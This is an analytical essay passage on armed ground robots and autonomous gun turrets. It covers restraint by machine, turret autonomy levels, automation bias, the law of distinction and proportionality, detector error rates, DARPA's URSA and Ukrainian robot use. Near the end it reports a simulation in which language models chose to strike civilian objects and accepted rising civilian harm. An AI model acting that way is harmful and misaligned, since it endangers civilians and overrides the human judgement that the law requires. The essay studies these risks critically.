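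Restraining someone by hand is the task with the least evidence. The first difficulty is grip. Suppose a gripper holds a man's forearm from two sides and he pulls away with a force of 300 newtons, roughly the weight of 30 kg. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each side has to press with 300 newtons to stop the arm slipping out (2 × 0.5 × 300 = 300). ISO/TS 15066, a safety specification for industrial robots that work beside people, limits sustained force on the forearm to about 160 newtons. The limit is based on pain, so exceeding it would not necessarily injure him, but it would leave little room for error. A handcuff does not need this force, because the hand cannot pass through the ring, but the robot would first have to close it around a moving wrist.

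Most adults could pull free of an arm like Spot's, while a large bomb-disposal arm could hold almost anyone but could also break bones. An operator watching delayed video cannot feel whether the arm is holding someone or injuring him. Software could measure the person's resistance but could not easily determine its cause. Someone may pull away because he is fighting or because his arm is already broken, and a gripper that tightens whenever it slips would hurt a person with a broken arm more.

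Putting weight on the back of someone lying face down can also stop him breathing, and an unconscious person can choke. A soldier can feel a prisoner go limp and turn him over. The arm trials described earlier used doors, drawers and bowls, and did not measure how often a robot injures someone who resists. Without published figures on such injuries, there is no basis for claiming that a robot restrains people more gently than a soldier does.

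Less-lethal weapons would let a robot use force without touching anyone. John Canning, an early American advocate of limits on autonomous weapons, proposed arming robots with non-lethal weapons or letting them attack only the enemy's weapons. He imagined diamond-tipped saws that would cut up rifles. Sparrow doubts this is practical and prefers the term "sub-lethal". Rubber bullets can hit an eye or a temple, gas can suffocate people with asthma, and microwave weapons can burn people who cannot move away. The Chemical Weapons Convention also prohibits tear gas and other riot-control agents as a method of warfare, so a robot could not lawfully use them to clear an enemy-held building.

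Such weapons would make some mistakes less deadly, but the robot would still have to recognise surrender, because Article 41 prohibits attacking a person who has given up, even with a rubber bullet. They may be most useful when there is real doubt, such as when a man keeps walking towards the robot and does not respond to its loudspeaker. He may be deaf, concussed or unable to understand the language.

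### Care after capture

So far, robots have helped care for prisoners mainly by transporting them. In January 2026, a ground robot carried a Russian whom Ukrainian forces had already captured from their positions to another group of soldiers, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026), which relied on DevDroid's account. Using a robot can help fulfil the duty to move prisoners out of danger, and it spares soldiers from escorting them on foot while exposed to drones. The prisoner faces the same risks as wounded Ukrainians evacuated by robot.

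Most other care still needs a person. A robot can bring water and bandages, but a man with a shattered arm may be unable to use them. The apparently bloodied soldier near Lyman needed someone to check whether and where he was bleeding. Waiting can be dangerous for unhurt prisoners too. Horbatenko says Russian forces try to kill their own men when they see them surrendering, so a robot that keeps prisoners in the open until soldiers arrive may expose them to fire.

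## Gun turrets and the steps a machine performs

The machine gun that three Russian soldiers walked up to near Lyman was mounted on a turret. Software can already do much of the work of operating one. An attack with a gun has seven steps: detecting a possible target, tracking it as it moves, identifying it, deciding whether to attack, aiming, firing and assessing the result. Tracking and aiming are the easiest to automate because they are mostly geometry. Identifying a target and deciding whether to attack depend on who a person is and what he is doing, which a camera may not show.

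### Three turrets compared

CROWS, the Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station, is the US Army's standard turret for crewed vehicles. The gunner sits under armour and uses a screen and joystick to operate a machine gun on the roof. The SGR-A1 was a fixed sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed for South Korea's border with the North. Bullfrog, from the American start-up Allen Control Systems, shoots down drones with an ordinary machine gun. Roaten reports in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon* that the Marine Corps chose Bullfrog in July 2026 for a small air-defence vehicle, and that the company says the US Army and Navy have already deployed it.

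The table covers the steps up to firing. The CROWS column is based on *Equipment Piece of the Week Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station CROWS* (2012), an Army fact sheet. The SGR-A1 column is based on *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The Bullfrog column is based on TechSpot.

| Step | CROWS | SGR-A1 | Bullfrog |
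|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | camera sweeps a preset sector, gunner watches the screen | software | software |
| Tracking | software, once the gunner has locked on | software | software |
| Identifying | gunner | software recognises a human, operator does the rest | software |
| Deciding | gunner | operator | operator |
| Aiming | gunner, with automatic corrections | operator | software |
| Firing | gunner | operator | operator gives the command |

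Ukraine's gun robots fall somewhere between CROWS and Bullfrog in how much the machine does. The Droid TW 12.7's turret steadies the gun, tracks targets the operator has designated and calculates the aim, while the operator decides whether to fire, according to Army Recognition's *Ukraine's TW 12.7 combat droid outflanks Russian MT-LB carrier*. The Defence Ministry says extra equipment for the Droid TW can also detect and recognise targets automatically, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Ministry unveils AI-powered Droid TW combat robot* (2025).

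Automatic detection mainly helps an operator who would otherwise watch a screen for hours. DevDroid, which makes these robots, offers one mode that alerts the operator to any movement in the picture and another that looks only for people, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms*. In an inhabited street, the first mode would also react to moving curtains and stray dogs, and the second would presumably pick out residents as well as soldiers.

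Tracking software finds the same object in each new video frame so the turret can keep pointing at it. NSWC Dahlgren Division (2021), a US Navy weapons laboratory, described a tracker for Army vehicles that runs a neural network on the turret's daylight and thermal video. The laboratory presents it as an aid to the operator, although the project leader also wanted to speed up engagements. Trackers can make mistakes when objects overlap. If the target walks behind a parked van and somebody else comes out, the gun may follow the wrong person, so the operator has to check the target again before firing.

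Automatic aiming is most useful at long range. A bullet averaging 750 metres per second takes 0.4 seconds to travel 300 m, and a man running across the line of fire at 5 metres per second covers 2 m in that time. Across a street 15 m wide, he moves only 10 cm before the bullet arrives. CROWS measures the distance with a laser and automatically aims ahead of a moving target.

CROWS crews can also program no-fire zones, directions in which the gun will not shoot. These may keep a burst away from a hospital if somebody knows where the hospital is. Aiming can fail separately from firing, as it did when the SWORDS turret moved without a command.

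The Army's list of CROWS functions does not include assessing the effect of a burst, so the gunner judges it from the screen. A man who drops after a burst may be dead, wounded or taking cover. Software that tracks his outline has no information about his wounds, so it cannot determine whether a second burst would be lawful.

### The dispute over the SGR-A1

*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) reports that the SGR-A1 could detect a person up to two miles away by day and one mile by night. It could give a spoken warning and recognise raised hands, and it carried a light machine gun with a range of 800 m. Samsung's engineers programmed it to treat any human in the Demilitarized Zone, the fortified strip between the two Koreas, as an enemy, so it only had to detect a human being to identify a target. The rule made some sense in a place without civilians, although it would also have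 applied to a defector, and in a city it would treat every resident as an enemy.

Reports disagree about whether the sentry could fire without a human command. Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, said in 2007 that a human "should" make the ultimate decision about shooting. Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot could make that decision, but the word "should" is weak evidence for this. He also cites a university report for the US Navy that described an autonomous mode. Samsung denied that the gun could fire automatically, but Velez-Green points out that neither the company nor South Korea could have admitted to this capability after the bad publicity.

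Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against autonomous weapons and had no reason to understate the danger, described a robot that fires "if a human grants the command". SIPRI reports that the sentry could only alert an operator, who then took control, and that each robot needed at least an operator and a commander. This evidence suggests that a human controlled the firing, but it does not rule out an unused or undisclosed autonomous firing mode.

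Sources also disagree about where South Korea used the sentry. Velez-Green wrote that the army had reportedly tested it in the Demilitarized Zone in 2010 and that several were operational. SIPRI says South Korea never fielded it there, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons in the zone. It says South Korea tried the sentry in Afghanistan and Iraq instead. South Korea had retired it by 2017.

### Aim assistance and target selection

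When an operator picks the target and software aims the gun, a software error usually causes a miss, though the stray shots can still kill somebody in a crowded street. If software picks the target, an error can make the gun fire at a person nobody chose to attack, and better aiming makes it more likely that the person is hit.

American policy distinguishes weapons by whether a person or the machine selects the target, and this distinction also matters for the legal duty to verify targets. An operator using aim assistance can check the particular man in the sights. If the software selects targets automatically, the last person to exercise judgement may be whoever switched the gun on, and that person has to be confident in advance about everyone the software might select.

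Lawyers disagree about whether such confidence is ever possible. SIPRI summarises one view that a fully automatic sentry is always unlawful, because it cannot distinguish civilians or weigh the harm to them against the military gain. Under the opposing view, it is lawful where an army can reasonably expect no civilians to be present and the use of force would be proportionate, as in the Demilitarized Zone. Under either view, the same gun would be unlawful in an inhabited city.

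Automatic selection is much less controversial when the targets are missiles. Active protection systems, which shoot down projectiles about to hit a tank, have to act too fast for anyone to approve the shot. The 17 models SIPRI identified all do everything from detection to interception by themselves. Their sensors measure an object's speed and path, which is far easier than working out whether a man with a rifle wants to surrender.

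Changing a gun's settings can move it from one category to the other. DODAAM, another South Korean company, originally intended its Super aEgis II sentry to do everything autonomously. Prospective customers worried about mistakes, so the company added a mode in which an operator has to enter a password and give the command to shoot. A second mode lets the sentry fire while an operator supervises, and a third lets it fire without supervision. DODAAM said all its users had chosen the first mode, but their guns can still run in the other two.

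The strategy chief of the company that makes the Bullfrog turret told Wired, "Our system is fully autonomous-capable," as quoted in Futurism's *Computer Vision Murder*, and added that the company was waiting for the government to determine its needs. *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round* (Mathews, 2025) reports that the company has also maintained that a UN resolution on autonomous weapons will not affect it, because humans remain in full control. Both statements can be true, since soldiers can keep control of a turret that is capable of full autonomy.

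Outlets also disagree about Bullfrog. Janes calls it fully autonomous with a human "on the loop", while TechSpot says an operator has to approve firing. Under the Pentagon's definitions, those would be different kinds of weapon. TechSpot also noticed company footage in which the turret switches from aerial to ground targets, with no visible safeguard against selecting people. A promotional video is weak evidence of how the military versions behave, but it suggests that the restriction to drones lies partly in software.

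Removing the approval step would require testing and, under American policy, senior review, but it might not require new hardware. Bondar and Mande argue in a CSIS paper that software which selects targets and directs weapons should itself count as an autonomous weapon system. Under that approach, an update that moved target selection from the operator to the software would need the same scrutiny as a new gun.

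### What a street does to a turret

In late 2009, the US Army held a test at Fort Carson, Colorado, that compared the CROWS turret with gunners who worked their weapons from behind armour shields. DOT&E's *CROWS*, a review by the Pentagon's test office, found that the turret was more accurate when firing at long range on the move and protected its operators better. But the operators struggled to spot enemies close to the vehicle. They were also slower to work out where enemy fire was coming from, because they could not see and hear their surroundings as an exposed gunner could.

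The cameras' limited fields of view are part of the reason. The daylight camera covered 47 degrees and the thermal camera 10. At a distance of 10 m, the daylight camera showed an area 8.7 m wide and the thermal camera one about 1.75 m wide, roughly the width of a double doorway. An operator would need 36 thermal views to look all the way round. More cameras would help, but they would also add video to a control link that may already be short of capacity.

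Short sight lines also leave little time to respond. An FPV drone flying at 100 km/h takes 29 seconds to cross Bullfrog's advertised range of 800 m, long enough for an operator to look and approve a shot. If the drone comes round a corner 50 m away, the operator has 1.8 seconds. The Super aEgis II turns at 60 degrees per second, so it would need three seconds just to face a target directly behind it.

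The same sentry can point 60 degrees up and 20 degrees down. Suppose its gun is 1.5 m above the ground in the middle of a 15 m street. It can hit windows up to about 14.5 m high on the wall directly beside it, around the fifth storey. It cannot hit the pavement within about 4 m, or a cellar opening next to the robot. Other turrets have different limits, and a robot tilted on rubble gains reach on one side and loses it on the other.

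Accurate aiming does not protect people the camera cannot see. Bullfrog's maker gives a pointing error of less than one minute of arc, or under half a centimetre across the street, but a machine-gun bullet can go through an interior wall and hit somebody in the next room. The operator may know from earlier reports that a family is sheltering there, but software working only from an image of the wall does not have that information. When the gun fires upwards at a drone, every bullet that misses also flies over the neighbourhood.

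The gun also runs out of ammunition quickly. At Bullfrog's 850 rounds per minute, a 200-round belt would last 14 seconds of continuous fire. Firing in short bursts makes the belt last longer, but people still have to reload armed robots by hand. CROWS has a device for cocking the weapon remotely, which may clear some stoppages, but others need someone at the gun. The test office found CROWS reliable, but it tested the turret on crewed vehicles, where a soldier can climb out to fix it. A robot alone in a contested street has no one to do this, so a single jam may leave it unable to fire.

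### Whether approving a suggestion is a judgement

"Human in the loop" once implied hands-on remote control. According to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024), it increasingly means that a person presses a "go" button with little insight into what the weapon is doing or why. The problem is worse with a turret if the operator sees only a picture that the software has already interpreted. The crew near Kharkiv spotted the cardboard sign because they also had a view from an aerial drone.

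Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people abandon their own view. In the first of two experiments, 135 volunteers saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a friendly one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say which symbol it had shown. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random. The volunteer then answered again and chose whether to launch a simulated missile.

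People's first answers were right in 72.1% of trials. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. If their first answers were equally good in those trials, they abandoned about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They still used some judgement, but the robot's random advice removed most of their advantage over guessing.

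The experiment mainly tested memory, and the researchers stress that it did not model real military targeting. A turret operator can look at the screen again, but the volunteers could not bring the symbol back. They could study the returned picture for as long as they liked, though, so time pressure does not explain their deference.

Military training may reduce automation bias, which is excessive reliance on a machine's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than the public, but this doesn't show that they did well enough to approve gunfire. They were volunteers answering a survey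 for a small course credit, and the study could not prove that their training made the difference.

Telling operators to distrust the machine would not solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

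More accurate software may even weaken the operator's check. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a turret's suggestions are right 99 times out of 100, an operator who approves them all will seem to be doing the job well until the turret makes the error that the operator was supposed to catch.

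Time pressure probably adds to this. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) draws on earlier research to warn that time pressure can make military oversight "more formal than meaningful". Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks. Neither the missile simulation nor the cadet survey reproduced the 1.8 seconds an operator might have at a street corner, so the size of the effect there is unknown. An army could measure it by giving operators some wrong suggestions in realistic training and counting how many they refuse.

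## Telling fighters from civilians in a city

An operator who approves a turret's suggestion has to decide whether the law allows an attack on the person in the sights. Software can already find people in a picture and, less reliably, weapons, but finding either does not show that somebody is a lawful target.

### What the law requires of each attack

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists three duties that international humanitarian law sets for every attack: distinguishing military objectives from civilians, satisfying the rule of proportionality and taking feasible precautions beforehand.

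The principle of distinction allows attacks on enemy soldiers at almost any time, even when they are asleep or unarmed, unless they are medics, chaplains or out of the fight (hors de combat). It protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes this exception as the way distinction works for individual civilians.

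A man burying a mine in the road is a lawful target while he does it. If he is a civilian who did this once, the law protects him again the next morning, even if he is wearing the same clothes. If he fights regularly for an armed group, he may remain a lawful target. An unarmed woman directing mortar fire by phone can be a lawful target, while a shopkeeper who keeps a rifle by the door usually isn't. A camera can show the phone and the rifle, but not who is on the other end of the call or why the shopkeeper wants a gun. Where there is doubt, Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to treat the person as a civilian.

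Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for this comparison. Correctly identifying a sniper at a window is not enough to establish that a robot may fire grenades into an apartment where a family also lives.

Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce the danger to civilians, warning them when circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. What is feasible depends partly on the risk to the attacker. Arguably, an army that sends a robot should therefore take more precautions than one that sends soldiers.

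New information can also change a judgment about a target within minutes. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a fictional operation in a city. An AI assistant reports that a hostile convoy has passed set coordinates and is now a valid target. After a drone finds wounded soldiers, the assistant reports that there is no valid target and that nobody may endanger the wounded or children. To revise a judgment based on map position, somebody or something had to notice who was there. The scenario doesn't show that software could do this reliably.

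### How software finds people, and when it fails

A detector is a neural network trained on pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labeled them. Training adjusts the network until its boxes and labels match the human ones. Given a new picture, the detector produces boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1, and discards those that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more real objects. Researchers measure false alarms with precision, the share of detections that are correct, and misses with recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds.

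"Person" and "rifle" are workable labels because people can usually agree on them from the picture. "Fighter" is much harder to label. If people label fighters by appearance, the network learns their assumptions about clothes, age and sex. If an army labels the people it attacked earlier as fighters, the network also learns to repeat the army's past mistakes.

Even finding people is difficult in conditions that the training images didn't cover. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new military footage from France and Norway. The footage contained 3,316 frames with 5,414 labelled people and 5,269 labelled vehicles, some partly hidden by trees, rain or snow. The best model's average precision, a score that combines precision and recall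 over all thresholds, approached 30%. The score also depends on how closely the box drawn around each target fits, so it is not the percentage of people found. The researchers concluded from the low score that military detectors still need military training data.

Extra training on drone pictures of Chinese cities and suburbs improved the detectors' results on pictures taken from the air but worsened them on pictures taken from the ground, as a ground robot's would be. The test also put tanks and civilian cars in the same class and gave all people one label, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a detector could tell fighters from civilians.

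Small and partly hidden objects are especially hard to detect. The detectors in that test worked on pictures 640 pixels wide. With the 47-degree view of the CROWS turret's daylight camera, a 90 cm rifle 100 m away would be about 7 pixels long, and much shorter if it pointed at the camera. Across a 15 m street, the same rifle would be about 45 pixels long. Zooming in makes the rifle cover more pixels, but the camera then shows less of the street.

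A model's accuracy in a particular place can also be far below its average. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) had a general image-recognition model sort 289 pictures of military vehicles from three Ukrainian videos by function, such as troop carrier or artillery. It was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third. The researchers attribute the variation to video quality. A crew that had tested the model only on the first two videos would have had no reason to expect the result on the third. Vehicles should also be easier to classify than people, because a vehicle's shape is strong evidence of its purpose.

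Fighters can make the task harder by wearing civilian clothes. The law forbids them to kill by pretending to be civilians, but some do it anyway. If they know that the software reacts to visible weapons, they have a reason to hide theirs. A growing share of the alarms would then be false, set off by unarmed people carrying crutches, tripods or lengths of pipe.

### Recognising weapons and intentions

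Weapon detectors can do well on still pictures. The one in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) was tested on 2,191 pictures that were not used in training. Of its detections, 94.3% were correct (precision), and it found 90.2% of the weapons (recall). But only 444 of the pictures contained no weapon. On most inhabited streets, most images would contain no weapon. The detector would have many more chances to raise a false alarm, so a much smaller share of its detections would be correct.

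A detector's training data also has to resemble the weapons and streets it will encounter. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) found that public datasets mostly showed guns and knives in places outside India. The researchers filmed 15 scenes with a smartphone and selected 336 frames to add blunt weapons and Indian surroundings. An army entering an unfamiliar city would need to fill a similar gap, probably with less time to film.

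Recognising what people are doing is harder still. The nearest large public tests use UCF-Crime, a collection of real surveillance videos sorted by type of crime. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) tested four vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, on 950 crime videos. They gave the models one frame per second and asked, for example, whether it showed fighting. The most reliable model flagged something in just over 66% of the videos. It also cut the time that people would need to review the footage by more than 85%, which is useful to a detective who doesn't need an immediate answer.

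Analyzing each video frame separately is a serious limitation for an armed robot, because a man picking up a rifle can look the same in a single frame as a man laying one down. Video models that follow movement might tell the two apart, but they need more computing power.

*Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (2025) used the same collection but tested whether three models could name the type of crime or label the video normal. The best was right 65% of the time and the other two about half the time. The models tended to answer "normal" when uncertain and were exceptionally good at recognising normal videos, so they must have scored below these averages on the crimes. Defaulting to "normal" would be the safer tendency in an armed robot. Both studies used fairly small models, and the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher. But even a high score would not show that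 a model could recognise direct participation in hostilities, because burglaries and brawls are not acts of war.

Better vision may not fix all of these errors. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, studied why vision-language models wrongly warn that an excavator is about to hit a worker. The two models had registered where the worker and the machine were, but the presence of a worker influenced their hazard scores 2.4 and 3.2 times as much as the worker's distance from the machine. One of the models correctly identified only 36% of the safe scenes as safe. When Zhou made its answer depend on the positions it had registered, that share rose to 58%, and the model caught the same share of real hazards as before.

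A model trained mostly on images of people holding rifles may similarly report an armed man when he is only standing near a rifle that leans against a wall, even if it locates both correctly. Zhou's correction suggests that engineers can reduce such errors, but a system that raises a false alarm in 42% of safe scenes is still far too unreliable to aim a gun.

### Why most of the people flagged may be civilians

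Suppose a robot watches 1,000 people in a district, including 20 fighters, and its classifier correctly identifies 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians. The classifier and all of these figures are invented.

| | Flagged as fighters | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 fighters | 19 | 1 |
| 980 civilians | 49 | 931 |

The classifier flags 68 people, of whom only 19 (about 28%) are fighters. It misclassifies the same proportion of fighters and civilians, but there are 49 times as many civilians. If half the people were fighters, 95% of those flagged by the same software would be fighters. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use for predicting whom a gun is likely to hit without an estimate of what share of the people in the street are fighters.

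If the classifier caught 19 of the 20 fighters among the original 1,000 people, it could wrongly flag only one civilian and still have 95% of the people it flagged be fighters. It would have to identify about 99.9% of the civilians correctly.

Checking everyone twice would help a great deal if the errors were independent, leaving about 18 fighters and two or three civilians. But the same software, given the same view of a man carrying a length of pipe, is likely to repeat its mistake. A useful second check needs different information, such as a view from another angle, an hour of earlier video or advice from somebody who knows the neighbourhood.

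Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, provide an example of rare targets and frequent alarms. Their security cameras use software from a company called Omnilert to detect guns. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that a state watchdog found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it passed on required a call to the police. Together, these figures imply that fewer than 4 in every 10,000 flagged objects led to a necessary call. Not all the others were errors, since some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

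On 20 October 2025 the software flagged a student holding a bag of crisps. A later lawsuit alleges that the software gave a 90% probability of a gun. The network computes such a score from the picture, and the score can be badly wrong if guns were much more common in the training pictures than they are outside a school. The Banner, a local news outlet, reported that the watchdog attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand.

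Safety staff looked at the picture and cancelled the alert within two minutes. Eleven minutes later the school's principal, who had missed the cancellation, reported the original alert to a police officer, and armed police came. The human check had worked, but the cancelled alert was still on other people's phones. If robots in a unit share targets, an operator's rejection would have to reach every screen and gun in that unit.

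Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025, in which its software allegedly failed to detect the gun. Lowering the detection threshold to catch more guns would produce more alarms like the one in Maryland. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that a school switched off a different product after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

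### URSA and the idea of testing people's reactions

DARPA's URSA programme was meant to help American troops identify hostile people in cities before meeting them, using more than their appearance. Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018) describes a plan to combine drones and sensors with measurements of how people responded to events around them, including events created by the system. FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019) reports that four companies received a total of $22.6 million for the first phase.

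Philip Root, the Army lieutenant colonel who managed URSA, compared it to a traffic checkpoint, where soldiers put out a stop sign, then perhaps fire a flare, and learn something from whether the driver obeys. In URSA, a drone would approach an unknown person in the street and deliver a warning or an instruction, such as to turn north. It would watch the response and might try again with a different signal, such as a laser spot on the ground. The video, location and responses would go to a human, who would decide what to do. Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019) reports that Root wanted more human involvement as suspicion grew. He also discussed using a ground robot, but expected people to react badly if one crawled up to them.

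The method adds evidence that a photograph lacks. To continue the invented example, suppose that 80% of fighters ignore a warning but only 20% of civilians do. Ignoring a warning then multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by four, which raises the probability from 2% to about 7.5%. Three ignored warnings would raise it to 57% if each response were independent of the others. Often they wouldn't be, since a deaf man would ignore all three spoken warnings because he couldn't hear them.

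Root recognised many of these problems. He told FCW that people might not hear the message, that innocent suspects are often the angriest, and that somebody having a bad day might throw a rock at the drone. He also admitted that URSA could end up "terrorizing the population". Yet in the same interview he said that once civilians had been given every chance to leave, anyone left "would then have hostile intent", before adding that people who stayed outside might have a very good reason. That last point is much closer to the law, under which a warning is a precaution for the attacker to take and civilians who ignore it remain civilians.

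DARPA brought in lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and other academics before it awarded the contracts. The panel met every quarter and gave written guidance. One adviser, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One that he was comfortable with machines presenting facts but less so with them making judgements. He said machines of the time weren't good at determining whether someone was a combatant. The distinction between fact and judgement is harder to maintain on a screen, where putting a red box around a man who ignored two warnings adds a judgement to that fact.

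Root planned tests for fiscal year 2021 and said he was not convinced that URSA would work. DARPA's public page on the programme, *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy*, explains its aims and states that humans will make the final decision, but gives no error rates. The method is plausible, and the advisers were involved unusually early, but neither shows that probing people separates fighters from civilians better than watching them does.

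### Could a machine do better than a frightened soldier?

Soldiers can be badly placed to tell fighters from civilians. In Root's checkpoint example, a van approaches at 55 miles an hour, and they have 15 seconds to decide whether it is full of explosives or children. The van covers about 370 m in that time, so they would have less time on a city street where a bend hid it until it was closer.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) distinguishes quick, practised reactions from careful deliberation. Training can speed up reactions somewhat but not deliberation, which stress and fatigue make harder. A machine feels no fear, as Arkin pointed out, and it doesn't get tired. It can compare a thermal picture with an hour of recorded movement and apply the same threshold at the end of a night as at the beginning.

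When civilians far outnumber fighters, soldiers can also mistake many civilians for fighters. In the invented district, a soldier who classified 90% of each group correctly would wrongly pick out 98 civilians, twice as many as the software. Demanding near perfection from the machine while accepting the soldier's errors could therefore lead to more civilian deaths. The comparison is a little unfair to soldiers, who don't sort every passer-by and may know a lot about the street. Different soldiers also make different mistakes, whereas all robots with the same software may make the same one.

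Devitt proposes that commanders, with expert help and extensive simulation, set out in advance what an autonomous system may do. Devitt takes the idea from the directives in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. The machine would then apply a considered human judgement when there is too little time for a person to make one. The approach suits missile defence better than street fighting, because commanders have to foresee the situation, and Devitt leaves open whether such systems can be predictable enough.

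*Warfare* (2026) takes the opposing view, arguing that a lawful machine would have to understand the context in which force is appropriate as well as tell combatants from civilians. Labelling someone a combatant or a civilian does not settle proportionality, which requires someone to weigh a military gain against possible deaths. When the panel was considering how much harm a message or a warning shot might do, Root said that URSA's contractors "just want a number". Engineers can supply one, but in choosing it they would be making the legal judgement.

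This argument is less decisive than it sounds, because soldiers also follow rules of engagement that commanders and lawyers wrote beforehand, rather than working out the law in each encounter. A machine could follow some of the same rules. The difficulty is noticing when the rules no longer fit, for example when someone who meets the criteria for a fighter is a boy carrying his father's rifle home.

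A lack of fear does not guarantee restraint either. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose military actions. All three targeted civilian objects. LLaMA 3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 did so 0.90 times. The models also accepted more harm to civilians later in the simulations than at the start. Misidentification did not cause these attacks, so better recognition would not have prevented them. The models are old by the standards of late 2026 and were planning campaigns, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would control a turret.

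None of these tests compared soldiers and software on the same scenes. A useful trial would compare them in a training town that neither had seen, with actors whose roles the organisers knew. Fighters would be rare, some would wear civilian clothes and adapt their behaviour to the software, and some people's status would change during the scene. Soldiers, remote operators, software and operators assisted by software would all get the same time to decide. The organisers would count both the civilians mistaken for fighters and the fighters missed.

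Such a trial would need to include about 3,000 different civilians, with none wrongly flagged, to show with 95% confidence that the software wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000. If the software did better than soldiers, including in cases that depended on conduct and context, the argument for using it to identify fighters would be much stronger. But if it did no better than remote operators, its advantage over soldiers would probably come from keeping people out of danger.

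Proportionality would be harder to test because the cases have no agreed right answers. Organisers could ask several military lawyers to judge each case separately, then check whether the software's answers differed from the lawyers' answers more than those differed from one another. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it objects to the loss of human judgement over the use of force, which even good test results would not restore.

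## What armed ground robots have done in combat

Nearly all the evidence about armed ground robots in combat comes from the war in Ukraine, where most ground robots carry supplies and casualties. Small armed robots have done much better there than the Uran-9 did earlier in Syria, but the record consists of a few well-publicised fights, mostly in woods and fields.

### How much Ukraine and Russia use them

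Ukrainian industry delivered about 2,000 ground robots in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute. The government planned to contract for 50,000 in 2026. According to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, the government's online marketplace had handled just over 3,000 orders by mid-May and delivered about a third of them, although military units also buy robots directly. The number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May.

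The table combines two sets of figures for 2026 from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. The mission figures come from *Robots at work* (2026), and the figures for strikes on Russian robots come from *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026).

| Month | Ukrainian supply and evacuation missions | Russian ground robots struck by Ukrainian drones |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 460 |
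| February | 7,960 | 293 |
| March | 9,072 | 215 |
| April | 11,028 | 223 |
| May | 14,059 | 323 |
| June | 16,664 | 370 |
| July | 19,940 | 456 |
| August | 25,143 | 511 |

*Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi) reports 2,931 missions in November 2025. The ministry counted more than 31,000 in October 2026 (DSnews, 2026), a roughly tenfold increase in eleven months.

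Units record these missions in DELTA, the army's battlefield-management system, and specialists at Brave1 check them. Each confirmed mission earns points that a unit can exchange for drones, jammers and more robots. The checks make invented missions less likely, but the points give units a reason to log trips they might once have left out, so some of the growth may come from better record-keeping.

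The ministry's totals leave out combat, so they don't show what share of missions is combat. In one experienced unit, the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). In September 2025 an officer of Ukraine's ground forces put supply and evacuation at only 47% of missions, according to Small Wars Journal. The rest were not necessarily combat, because robots also do a lot of engineering work, such as laying mines.

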